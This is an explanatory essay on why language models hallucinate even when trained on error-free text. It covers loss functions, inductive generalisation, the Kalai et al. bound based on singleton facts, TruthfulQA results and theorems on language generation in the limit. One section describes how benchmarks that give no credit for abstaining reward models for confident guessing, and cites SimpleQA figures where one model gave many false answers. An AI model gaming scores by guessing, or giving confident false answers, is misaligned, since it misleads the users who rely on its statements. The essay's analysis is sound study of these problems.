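# Why language models trained on true text can still produce false statements

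## What it means for a language model to preserve truth

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and uses those probabilities to write. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. A model learns from a training corpus, a collection of text that often contains trillions of words from websites, books and articles. Language models write fluently, but some of what they write is false. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination.

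A language model trained only on true statements could still produce false ones, because it writes sentences that are not in its training corpus, and nothing in the way it arrives at them guarantees their truth. Models do also repeat falsehoods from their training text, but that cannot be the whole explanation for their false statements. The rest of the explanation depends on what training measures and what kind of inference leads from the old sentences to the new ones.

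### Predicting the next word

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, the model receives a stretch of text from the corpus and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be". The training procedure then compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. The size of the mismatch is the loss. Pietsch, in *Nothing New Under the Sun*, sets out the usual formula, the cross-entropy loss:

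L = −Σ p(i) log q(i)

Here q(i) is the probability the model gives to token i, and p(i) is 1 for the token that actually follows and 0 for every other token. Every term except the one for the actual token is therefore zero, so the loss is −log q for that token. Using natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gave 0.1. The training procedure adjusts the model's numerical weights to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole corpus. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict text.

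The base model generates text by computing the probabilities for the next token after an opening, adding one token, and repeating the process with the longer text. It doesn't have to add the most probable token, and according to Pietsch, the writing is most human-like when the program occasionally selects a less probable one. A model can therefore write a wrong word even when it gives most of the probability to the right one.

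The formula has no term for truth. It treats a true sentence and a superstition the same way, as a series of tokens to predict. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also notes that the statements in the corpus are not labeled true or false.

A model trained to predict text is not necessarily indifferent to truth in everything it does. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference from "the model learned by predicting tokens" to "predicting tokens is all the model does". Knowing facts helps a model predict text, so training can teach it many of them. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) cites results for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The model answered 44% of the questions correctly across a wide range of standardised tests, well above chance, and its accuracy correlated with its confidence (r = 0.81). Learning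 to predict text does not guarantee that a model's statements will be true, but developers can reward truthfulness afterwards through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

### Deduction and induction

Logic does offer a guarantee. A truth-preserving inference, which logicians call valid, cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* has this example:

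All human beings are mortal.
Madonna is a human being.
Therefore, Madonna is mortal.

Anyone who accepts both premises but denies the conclusion contradicts themselves. A valid argument guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true, as they are when they come from an error-free corpus. Words must also keep the same meaning from premise to conclusion, a condition included in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*. The limitation is that the conclusion adds no information and only makes explicit what the premises already contain.

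Induction adds information. In *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson describes it as inference from the observed to the unobserved, or to general laws. For example, bread of a certain appearance has nourished people so far, so we infer that the next similar loaf will too. Such reasoning is often sensible but sometimes wrong. Even if every swan someone has seen was white, the next one may be black.

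Pietsch argues that language models rely on induction both when they learn and when they write. In training they infer general relationships from particular texts, and in writing they apply those relationships to sequences of tokens that may have no exact match in the corpus. He attributes their success to this use of induction, but it also leaves them open to failure. A model can produce valid deductive arguments, but if it learned to argue from examples, it relied on induction there too, and may have learned a rule that only resembles a valid one on those examples.

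For a model with an error-free corpus, it helps to sort the possible outputs into four kinds. Suppose that the corpus contains "Paris is the capital of France". The model may produce:

- a copy: "Paris is the capital of France";
- a paraphrase: "France's capital is Paris";
- a deduction: "France has a capital";
- a generalisation, which goes beyond what the corpus settles: "Istanbul is the capital of Turkey", by the rule that a country's largest city is its capital.

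Deductions and generalisations are novel outputs, meaning statements that neither appear in the corpus nor paraphrase anything in it. If the corpus is true, only generalisations can be false. A statement's category depends on how it relates to the corpus, not on how the model produced it. "France has a capital" follows from a true sentence in the corpus, so it is true even if the model reached it by a lucky guess. An attempted paraphrase that changes the meaning does not count as a paraphrase, and it may be false.

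A true sentence stays true when copied only if its truth does not depend on who writes it, where or when. When Evans and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the closest supermarket, GPT-3 gave its location as the corner of Main Street and Elm Street. That might be true for some people in the United States, but it was false for the researchers, who were in Oxford.

### Three capitals

A very small corpus shows how generalisation goes wrong. Suppose the corpus is "Paris is the capital of France", "Rome is the capital of Italy" and "Madrid is the capital of Spain", and the model predicts each word from only the word before it. The model learns that a sentence starts with Paris, Rome or Madrid, each with probability 1/3. It learns that "is the capital of" always comes next, and that "of" is followed by France, Italy or Spain, also with probability 1/3 each. Its choice of country therefore doesn't depend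 on which city started the sentence.

The model can therefore produce nine sentences, each with probability 1/9. Three of them are in the corpus. The six new ones, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy", are all false, so two thirds of the output is false. Training still worked correctly, because no other model that predicts each word from only the previous one achieves a lower loss on this corpus.

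A model with a memory of the whole sentence produces each of the three original sentences with probability 1/3, so it makes no errors and adds nothing new. Its loss per sentence is log 3, or about 1.10, against 2 log 3, or about 2.20, for the model with the short memory. Training would therefore favour the model with the longer memory, whether or not its sentences were true. If that model shifted a little probability to "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal", its loss on the corpus would rise by as much as if it had shifted the same amount to "Lisbon is the capital of Norway". The loss depends only on the probabilities of sentences in the corpus, and neither of these is in it.

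Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model which only reproduces an error-free corpus avoids errors but fails at density estimation, which means matching the wider distribution of text that the corpus samples. That model would give the sentence about Lisbon a probability of zero, even if the sentence turned up in new text. Real models do memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner cite evidence that they can memorise only so much and that they also write new text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, models that write new text will make errors even when trained on an error-free corpus.

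New sentences can also be true. If the model with the one-word memory is trained instead on "Paris is a capital", "Rome is a capital" and "Paris is a city", it will also produce "Rome is a city", which is new and true. The model has done the same thing as before, but this time the facts happened to allow swapping one city for another.

Current models use thousands of words of context and are unlikely to confuse the capitals of France and Italy for this reason. The example shows how truth can be lost, not how often these models err. The loss happens when a model treats two contexts as interchangeable although they differ in a way that matters. A better model makes finer distinctions, but a model that treated no two contexts alike would have no basis for writing anything new.

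### Odd numbers and primes

In the example of the capitals, the model was too simple to represent the corpus properly. A more capable model can still produce false statements because several rules may fit the corpus equally well. For example, a corpus might contain five true sentences stating that 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 are prime. The model may learn an implicit rule from these sentences, which is a regularity it follows although no sentence states it. The rule could be "call a number prime if it is prime" or "call a number prime if it is odd". Both fit all five sentences, but the second leads to "9 is prime", which is false because 9 is 3 times 3.

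No sentence in the corpus contradicts the rule that odd numbers are prime. According to OpenAI, the model sees only text to imitate, and no text marked as a mistake to avoid. A teacher could correct the rule by writing "9 is prime" on the board and crossing it out, but a corpus of true sentences contains no crossed-out ones.

One reply is that the absence of 9 from the examples is itself a clue. There are six odd numbers from 3 to 13, and five of them are prime. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the odd numbers has a loss of log 6 (1.79) for the choice of number, and one that spreads it evenly over the primes has a loss of log 5 (1.61). The clue is weak, and it helps only if the model can identify primes, which is harder than checking the last digit. Another reply is that a large corpus will contain the true sentence "9 is not prime". It surely will, so a large model is unlikely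 to get 9 wrong, but the difficulty remains for all the false statements that nobody has denied in writing.

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that real models moved between rules of this sort. They tested versions of two families of open models saved at different points during training. In one test, the prompt gave three correct sums (8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3) and asked for 68 − 60. The examples fit both ordinary arithmetic, which gives 8, and the rule "add one to the last answer", which gives 4. One model, OLMo3-32B, scored 81% on this kind of question after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion.

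Another of their tests concerned truth directly. The prompt contained correctly labeled claims that were obviously true or obviously false, such as the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The model then had to judge surprising claims, such as the claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Performance again rose and fell repeatedly during training. The prompt included false statements labeled "false", but these were not enough because "label what is true" and "label what sounds true" both gave the correct labels for the examples. A negative example helps only if the competing rules would label it differently.

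These tests are deliberately misleading, and the models took the rules from the prompt, so the scores do not measure how often a finished chatbot makes mistakes. On ten ordinary datasets, the models' performance was stable throughout training, and larger models followed the shallow rules less often. But the sums clearly show that true examples can lead a real model to a false answer.

### Reproduced and newly generated falsehoods

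A language model can thus produce a false statement either by reproducing false text or by generating something false from true text. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) draw a similar distinction in *TruthfulQA*. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely given the model's training text. They contrast this with a multiplication error, in which GPT-3 gave 1241 × 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643. The model had failed to generalise from its examples of multiplication, and had not learned the answer from a widespread belief.

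Evans and colleagues give three examples of falsehoods that GPT-3 reproduced in 2021. The model stated that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, that humans typically use 10% of their brain, and that cold weather shows global warming is a hoax. People write such things, and a model that imitates people well will write them too. This led to the prediction that larger models would get better at multiplication but worse at avoiding popular misconceptions. Lin and colleagues tested the part about misconceptions with 817 questions, many of which they selected because GPT-3 tended to get them wrong. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

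That trend has not lasted. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 update from the benchmark's creators, reports that more capable models now tend to score higher, apparently even without fine-tuning. The strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably performed close to human level, although in the new format it only had to choose between a true answer and a false one. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar ability, which suggests that fine-tuning does much to stop models from repeating what people wrongly believe.

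It can be hard to tell from a false answer alone whether the model repeated a false statement in its training text or produced a new one from true text. GPT-3 also generated the claim that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories. Perhaps someone wrote this in earnest and the model repeated it. Or perhaps the model learned from accurate descriptions of the stories and left out that they were fictional. Only a search of the training text could show which happened.

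The distinction affects which remedy works. Evans and colleagues list proposals to make training corpora more accurate, and removing false text would leave the model fewer falsehoods to repeat. But the sentences about capitals and primes were all true, so there was nothing to remove. Preventing the false rule about odd numbers would have required another true sentence, such as "9 is not prime", and preventing the confusion of the capitals would have required a model with a longer memory.

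## Why an error-free corpus still leads to false birthdays

In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Birthdays follow no rule, so even a model that perfectly remembered a million birthdays could not work out the next person's.

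Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model will produce errors even if its corpus contains none. They show that writing valid statements is in a sense harder than telling valid statements from invalid ones, because choosing one statement involves an implicit judgement about all the alternatives. So a model that can't tell the right birthday from the wrong ones will also write wrong ones, and the proof gives a minimum for how often. The proof does not depend on the model writing one word at a time or on any particular kind of neural network.

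### The Is-It-Valid problem

The proof starts from a finite set X of plausible strings, which are pieces of text that look sensible. Each string belongs either to the valid set V or to the error set E. If Mia Holdner's birthday is 1 April, V contains the sentence giving that date and E contains the 364 sentences giving other dates (ignoring leap years). The symbols |V| and |E| stand for the number of strings in each set.

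The training distribution p gives the probability, p(x), that a text from the source of the corpus is x. Since the source contains no errors, p gives the strings in E a total probability of zero. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that its own distribution, p̂, gives to the strings in E. If err is 0.2, one in five of the strings that the model writes is false.

The Is-It-Valid problem is to label each test string as valid (in V) or as an error (in E). Half of the strings are drawn from p, which produces only valid strings, and the other half are drawn uniformly at random from E. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of wrong labels. Tossing a coin or giving every string the same label yields a rate of 0.5.

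Any language model can take this test, even if it was never trained to judge anything, because it assigns a probability to every string. Kalai and colleagues treat a probability above 1/|E| as the label "valid" and any other as "error". The threshold is the probability each error would have if a model wrote only errors, all equally likely.

### The bound and its proof

For every base model and every error-free training distribution, Kalai and colleagues prove that

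err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The main term is twice the misclassification rate. A model that mislabels 10% of the test strings will write errors about 20% of the time, less two corrections. The first, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. For a single birthday it is 1/364. The second, δ, measures a mismatch between the model and its source. It equals |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of strings to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. This is the difference between how often the model writes strings from A and how often they occur in the source.

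For example, suppose a town has 100 residents. The source mentions each equally often, always with the right birthday, but the corpus is a sample that covers only 80 of them. There are 100 valid sentences and 36,400 errors, so the threshold is 1/36,400. A model that has all 100 names might give each of the 80 sentences in its corpus a probability of 1/100. It would then spread the remaining 20% of the probability evenly over all 365 dates for each of the other 20 residents, which gives each of those sentences 1/36,500, just below the threshold.

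Used as a classifier, this model accepts the 80 sentences from its corpus and rejects everything else. Its only mistakes are the other 20 true sentences, which make up 10% of the test. The sentences above the threshold account for 80% of the source and 80% of the model's output, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 20% − 0.3% − 0, or 19.7%. The actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a classifier can make. One is accepting an error, which happens when the model gives a false string a probability above 1/|E|. That string appears in the test with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), because errors make up half of the test and are all equally likely. The model therefore writes the string more than twice as often as it appears in the test. The same is true of all accepted errors combined.

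The classifier can also reject a valid string. Let B be the set of all strings at or below the threshold. Half of the test strings come from the source, so rejected valid strings make up p(B)/2 of the test, and doubling this gives p(B). The model writes strings from B with a probability of at least p(B) − δ. B contains at most |V| valid strings, and the model writes each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. Everything else the model writes from B is false, so it writes false strings from B with a probability of at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|.

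Adding the errors above the threshold to those below it gives the bound. In the town, 20% of the source's text is about the 20 residents missing from the corpus, and all of that text is true. The model also produces 20% of its text about them, but it can't concentrate that text on the right dates, so nearly all of it gives wrong ones.

### Why training makes δ small

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a model assigns to events and how often those events occur. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. The quantity δ measures miscalibration at only one threshold, so a low δ is a weak requirement. A model that gives every string the same probability has a δ of zero, even though it has learned nothing.

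Suppose the strings in A make up 80% of the source but only 70% of the model's output. One could multiply the model's probabilities for these strings by a number s slightly above 1, then rescale all the probabilities so they add up to 1. The multiplication lowers the loss by log s on a share p(A) of the text, and the rescaling raises it by log(1 + (s − 1)·p̂(A)) on all of the text. At s = 1, the slope of the loss is p̂(A) − p(A), and its absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, moving s slightly away from 1 in the right direction would reduce the loss, so training a model flexible enough to make this adjustment should leave δ small.

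The loss in this argument is an average over the source, not the corpus. A model that only repeats its corpus has infinite loss on the first new sentence, so the argument applies only to models that predict new text well, as developers want them to.

OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities agreed closely with its accuracy, but they agreed less well after reinforcement learning, which is further training that rewards preferred answers. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), the earlier version of this work, Kalai and Vempala caution that calibration on a multiple-choice test is not the same as calibration in free writing.

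### Birthdays that appear only once

For birthdays, err_iiv depends on how many people are missing from the corpus. Kalai and colleagues treat birthdays as arbitrary facts, meaning each one is a random date, independent of all the others. For a person missing from the corpus, the model does no better than chance on the Is-It-Valid problem. Training gives the model no information about that person's birthday, so we can treat the date as if it were drawn after training finished. If the model accepts 73 of the 365 dates, it has a 20% chance of accepting the right date and the same chance of accepting a random wrong one. It therefore mislabels the right date 80% of the time and a wrong date 20% of the time, which averages 50%. The average is the same however many dates the model accepts.

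Twice 50% is 100%, so nearly every birthday a calibrated model gives for people missing from the corpus is false. Its overall error rate is then roughly the share of birthday statements in the source that concern these people, which statisticians call the missing mass.

The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which goes back to Alan Turing, uses a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. It equals the fraction of the sample that consists of items appearing exactly once. For example, a corpus might contain 1,000 birthday statements, of which 200 concern people whose birthday it gives only once. If one of the 1,000 is picked at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't contain the same fact. The next statement will come from the same source in the same way, so it also has a chance of about 20% of being new.

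Kalai and colleagues call this fraction the singleton rate. They conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the corpus, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. These are percentages of statements, not people. If 200 of the corpus's 1,000 statements each concerned a different person and the other 800 concerned 100 celebrities with eight mentions each, two thirds of the people would appear only once, but the singleton rate would still be 20%. The error rate also depends on how often each person comes up, so large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong and make most of their errors on obscure people.

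The full theorem allows for prompts and for the answer "I don't know", and makes a deduction for chance. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% for 100 million examples and under 8% for one million. For 10,000 examples the theorem guarantees nothing. The minimum approaches 20% only in a very large corpus. It can't be much higher than 20%, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model whose error rate is about the singleton rate. That model memorises every birthday in its corpus and, for everyone else, either declines to answer or guesses evenly among the dates.

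Kalai and Vempala introduced the argument from facts that appear only once, in a version that left out prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". One of their examples is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria because of its reviews. A phone that suggests words should treat "sandwich" as likely after "tuna". But a program that writes whole sentences with the same probabilities will describe lunches that never happened. Kalai and Vempala think even a corpus covering most of the web contains many facts that appear only once, for example in the notes of public meetings. In many kinds of data, the share of items that appear once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

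The argument does not explain every hallucination. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times, in catalogues and other people's references, so few should be missing from a large corpus. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for them and suggest other causes, such as limits on how much a model can store. They also see no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, where a model can learn the rules.

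The 2025 bound covers more than arbitrary facts, because err_iiv includes misclassifications from any cause. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model handles text as tokens such as "D" and "EEP", not as letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, can count the single D by spelling the word in its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore attribute this error to a poor model. A better model can count letters but still can't work out a birthday it has never seen.

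### Models that escape the bound

A model can avoid errors by repeating only what is in its corpus, or by always answering "I don't know", a response that Kalai and colleagues count as valid. Neither contradicts the theorem. The table shows how the bound applies to three models of the town with 100 residents, assuming that "I don't know" never occurs in the source.

| Model | 2·err_iiv | δ | Minimum from the bound | Actual error rate |
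|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the 80 known birthdays and guesses the rest | 20% | 0% | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Only repeats the 80 known birthdays | 20% | 20% | below zero | 0% |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 100% | 100% | below zero | 0% |

The two models that make no errors have a large δ. One writes only about the 80 known residents, who account for just 80% of the source, and the other always writes a sentence that never occurs in the source, so both predict the source's text poorly. Other theoretical work describes a similar trade-off between validity and breadth.

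Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model can't be both well calibrated and free of errors when its source contains many arbitrary facts that its corpus lacks. This doesn't make hallucinations inevitable. They point out that one could build a system that answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Their model of arbitrary facts also assumes that each fact is worded in only one way. They expect error rates to be higher when there are several wordings, or when the corpus itself contains errors.

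### Why guessing survives later training

Fine-tuning could teach a model to answer "I don't know" about obscure birthdays, but Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing persists because developers optimise models for tests that reward it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses "10 September" for an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point and loses nothing if it is wrong.

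Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

Results for two OpenAI models show how accuracy scores can mislead. In OpenAI's summary of the research, Kalai and colleagues give 2025 results for SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer would give o4-mini a score of −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini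 a score of −4.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the main tests so that their instructions state a confidence target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model is right with probability q, its expected score for answering is q − (1 − q)·t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5 and 9 points for a target of 0.9. With a target of 0.5, a model that guesses a birthday at random loses almost a full point on average.

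This explanation is plausible, but it rests on an argument about incentives and a survey of tests. Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under both scoring rules to see whether one made it guess less. The two OpenAI models may also differ in many other ways.

### Objections and later results

Abbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, objects that this should surprise no one. He argues that developers train language models to produce fluent text, without labels for true and false, so we have no reason to expect the models to tell valid statements from invalid ones. He compares a language model to a 3D printer, which nobody expects to judge whether the objects it prints are fit for their purpose. He also thinks that rewarding expressions of uncertainty conflicts with the purpose of the training.

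Abbott is right that the loss does not measure truth, but missing labels can't be the whole explanation, because labels would not help with unseen birthdays. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program trained on millions of labeled pet photographs, which can learn to distinguish cats from dogs but will never learn to work out a pet's birthday from its picture. The argument from missing facts also explains why a model would be right about Einstein's birthday and wrong about an obscure person's, which Abbott's objection does not.

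The bound leaves open whether a model could stop hallucinating by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that under certain assumptions, a model that keeps producing statements from outside its corpus will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. They call the probability of producing a statement from outside the corpus the innovation rate. In the town, 20 of the 7,300 possible statements about the 20 missing residents' birthdays are true. Any of the 7,300 has a 1 in 365 chance of being true, however the model chooses it.

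Das and Srivastava also show that more data alone does not remove the problem as long as the model innovates. Kalai and Vempala's earlier guarantee, under the same basic assumptions, weakened as the corpus grew, which left some hope that a large enough corpus would eliminate hallucinations.

The result depends on the assumption that, given the corpus, all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. That assumption is reasonable for the birthdays of people missing from the corpus, but not for new outputs in general. In the earlier example, "Rome is a city" was new and true, but under the assumption, "Rome is a fish" would have been just as likely to be true. Das and Srivastava also define a fact as any statement that can occur in the source, so a true statement that cannot occur there counts as a hallucination.

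Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that enough good data can make hallucinations as rare as one likes. They were responding to a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that, in a certain formal setting, any language model will hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. Both results can hold because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. For example, suppose a number is drawn at random, with a probability of 1/2 for 1, 1/4 for 2, 1/8 for 3 and so on. There are infinitely many numbers above 20, but the chance of drawing any of them is less than one in a million.

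The proof uses a program called the Rote Memorizer. It stores the questions and answers in its training data, repeats the stored answer when a question comes up again, and otherwise returns an empty string. The proof assumes that all the training answers are acceptable and that the training questions come from the same distribution as the later ones. With enough data, the program has stored answers to almost every question it is likely to be asked.

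The amount of data needed grows exponentially with question length. For questions of up to 20 characters, using 26 letters and a space, the formula in the proof requires more than 10^30 examples. Suzuki and colleagues present the program to argue that the proof by Xu and colleagues can't explain the hallucinations people actually encounter, and that these must come from the data or the algorithm. They don't propose the program for practical use.

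This doesn't refute the argument about birthdays, and Suzuki and colleagues place Kalai and Vempala's result outside their scope. A corpus large enough for the Rote Memorizer contains almost every birthday that anyone asks about, so the minimum error rate is also close to zero. Real corpora are far smaller, and the Rote Memorizer succeeds without generalising.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

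Kalai and colleagues' proof treats recognising a valid statement as easier than producing one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) measured this difference, which they call the generation-verification gap. They made up 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, and fine-tuned eight open models on ten wordings of each. During training they tested whether the models could recall a fact, confirm it and reject a false version.

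The models learned to verify the facts before they could recall them. When training continued on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Davidson and colleagues then replaced the original answers in the training sentences with new ones. When asked to recall the answers, the models gave the new ones, but when asked to verify them, they often confirmed the old answers as well as the new. As with "9 is prime", the new sentences included no statement that the old answers were wrong.

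Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models from OpenAI and Google on share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. People write a lot about share prices, less about individual basketball games and very little about old lottery draws. Where coverage was poorest, the models could neither recall nor verify the facts. With more coverage they could verify facts that they couldn't reliably recall, and with still more they could do both. More reasoning effort made little difference to recall.

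For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time, so its average misclassification rate was 16%. Twice that is 32%, which is below the 50% error rate for recall and so consistent with the bound. The comparison is loose, because GPT 5.4 is not a base model and Davidson and colleagues asked it to judge each score instead of applying a threshold to its probabilities.

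These results weaken Abbott's comparison with a 3D printer, since the models could often judge a statement that they could not have produced. But verification this accurate would not be enough to find a birthday. A model that rejects 88% of the 364 wrong dates still accepts about 44 of them, and it either accepts the right date as well or rejects it too. The experiments with made-up facts are also limited evidence about base models, because Davidson and colleagues added those facts by fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can itself affect how often a model hallucinates.

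## Generating only valid statements from valid examples

No program can work out a birthday it hasn't seen, but many true statements follow a pattern that a program could learn from examples. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved that a learner that sees only valid examples can eventually produce only valid new ones, if it starts with a list of possible languages that includes the right one. The learner may make errors first, and for infinite lists the proof sets no limit on how long it keeps making them.

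Here, a language is any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English, the even numbers or the true statements about some subject.

### A game with valid examples

The proof concerns a game between a learner and an adversary. Both have a list of candidate languages, L1, L2, L3 and so on. The list may be infinite, and each language contains infinitely many strings. The adversary secretly chooses one candidate as the target, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in K eventually appears. After each string, the learner outputs a string. The learner succeeds if, from some step onwards, every string it outputs is in K and has not yet been revealed.

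Nobody tells the learner whether an output was right. It can check whether a string belongs to a particular candidate, such as L5, but not whether it belongs to K, because it doesn't know which candidate is K.

Suppose L1 is the multiples of 3, L2 is the even numbers, and the target is L2. The adversary reveals 6 and then 12, which fit both candidates. A learner working from L1 may output 3, which is wrong even though every example was right. The adversary then reveals 4, which rules out L1 because 4 is not a multiple of 3, so the error cannot recur. The adversary can delay such an example but must eventually reveal one.

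A more cautious learner would have output 18, because multiples of 6 belong to both candidates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, for a finite list of candidates, this strategy always works once the learner has seen a fixed number of different examples, and that this number depends only on the list. The strategy can fail when the list is infinite. Suppose each candidate is a sequence with a constant step, plus any finite set of extra numbers. After 5, 10 and 15, the target could be the multiples of 5, or it could be 100, 107, 114 and so on, with 5, 10 and 15 as extras. No new number belongs to every candidate that fits the examples, so any new number the learner outputs could be wrong.

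### Naming the language is harder

Mark Gold studied a harder version of the game in 1967, in which the learner must name the target and eventually stick to the right answer. He showed that this is impossible for many lists, and in 1980 Dana Angluin established exactly which lists allow it. It is impossible even for the list of all regular languages, which very simple machines can recognise.

A simplified version of the proof uses the candidates "all integers from 0 up", "all integers from −1 up", "all integers from −2 up" and so on, together with "all integers". The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 up". The learner must eventually guess this, or it would fail if that were the target. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 up", then reveals −2, and so on. Every integer is eventually revealed, so the target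 is "all integers", but the learner guesses wrong infinitely often.

The learner can easily generate valid strings from the same list without finding out which candidate is the target. It adds 1 to the largest number so far, and the result belongs to every candidate that fits the examples.

### The algorithm

A learner can keep producing invalid statements if it works from the first candidate that fits the examples and switches only when a new example contradicts it. This happens when an earlier candidate contains the whole target plus other items. Suppose L1 is all whole numbers and the target, L2, is the even numbers. Every example is even, so none contradicts L1, and the learner may output odd numbers forever.

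Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this with the idea of a critical candidate. A candidate is critical if it contains every string revealed so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate that also does. At step t, the learner:

1. takes the first t candidates on the list;
2. discards any that lack a revealed string;
3. finds the critical candidates among the rest;
4. chooses the critical candidate furthest down the list;
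5. outputs the first string in it that the adversary has not revealed.

If no candidate remains after the second step, the learner can output anything. The table shows a run where L1 is the multiples of 3 and L2 is the even numbers.

| Step | New example | Candidates that fit | Critical | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | L1 | L1 | 3 (wrong) |
| 2 | 12 | L1, L2 | L1 | 3 (wrong) |
| 3 | 4 | L2 | L2 | 2 |
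| 4 | 2 | L2 | L2 | 8 |

At step 2, L2 fits but is not critical, because some even numbers are not multiples of 3. If L1 were all whole numbers, both candidates would be critical and the learner would choose the even numbers. This is safe because even numbers are valid whichever candidate is the target.

To see why the method works in general, suppose K is number 50 on the list. The adversary eventually reveals every string in K, so the learner eventually discards any of the 49 earlier candidates that lacks one. After finitely many steps, every earlier candidate still on the list contains all of K, so K is critical and remains so. Any critical candidate further down the list must be a subset of K. Once the learner has reached step 50 and K is permanently critical, the learner always works from K or a subset of it.

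Checking whether one infinite set contains another might never finish. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore give a second version that compares the candidates only up to some string, and extends the comparison as it searches for an output. It only needs to check whether particular strings belong to particular candidates.

### Consistency and breadth

The learner may end up drawing its outputs from smaller and smaller parts of the target. In the first example, a learner that outputs only multiples of 6 never makes an error but misses two thirds of the even numbers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a learner could avoid errors without missing so much of the target.

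Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that for many lists it can't. In their main setting, the examples are independent random draws from a distribution that gives every string in K, and no other string, a positive probability. A trained generator's output set contains every string it has some chance of producing. They use three terms:

- Consistency means that, as the number of examples grows, the probability that the output set contains only unseen strings from K approaches 1.
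- Breadth means that the probability that the output set contains all the unseen strings from K approaches 1.
- Mode collapse is the failure to achieve breadth. The term comes from research on earlier generative models, which often produced only a few kinds of output.

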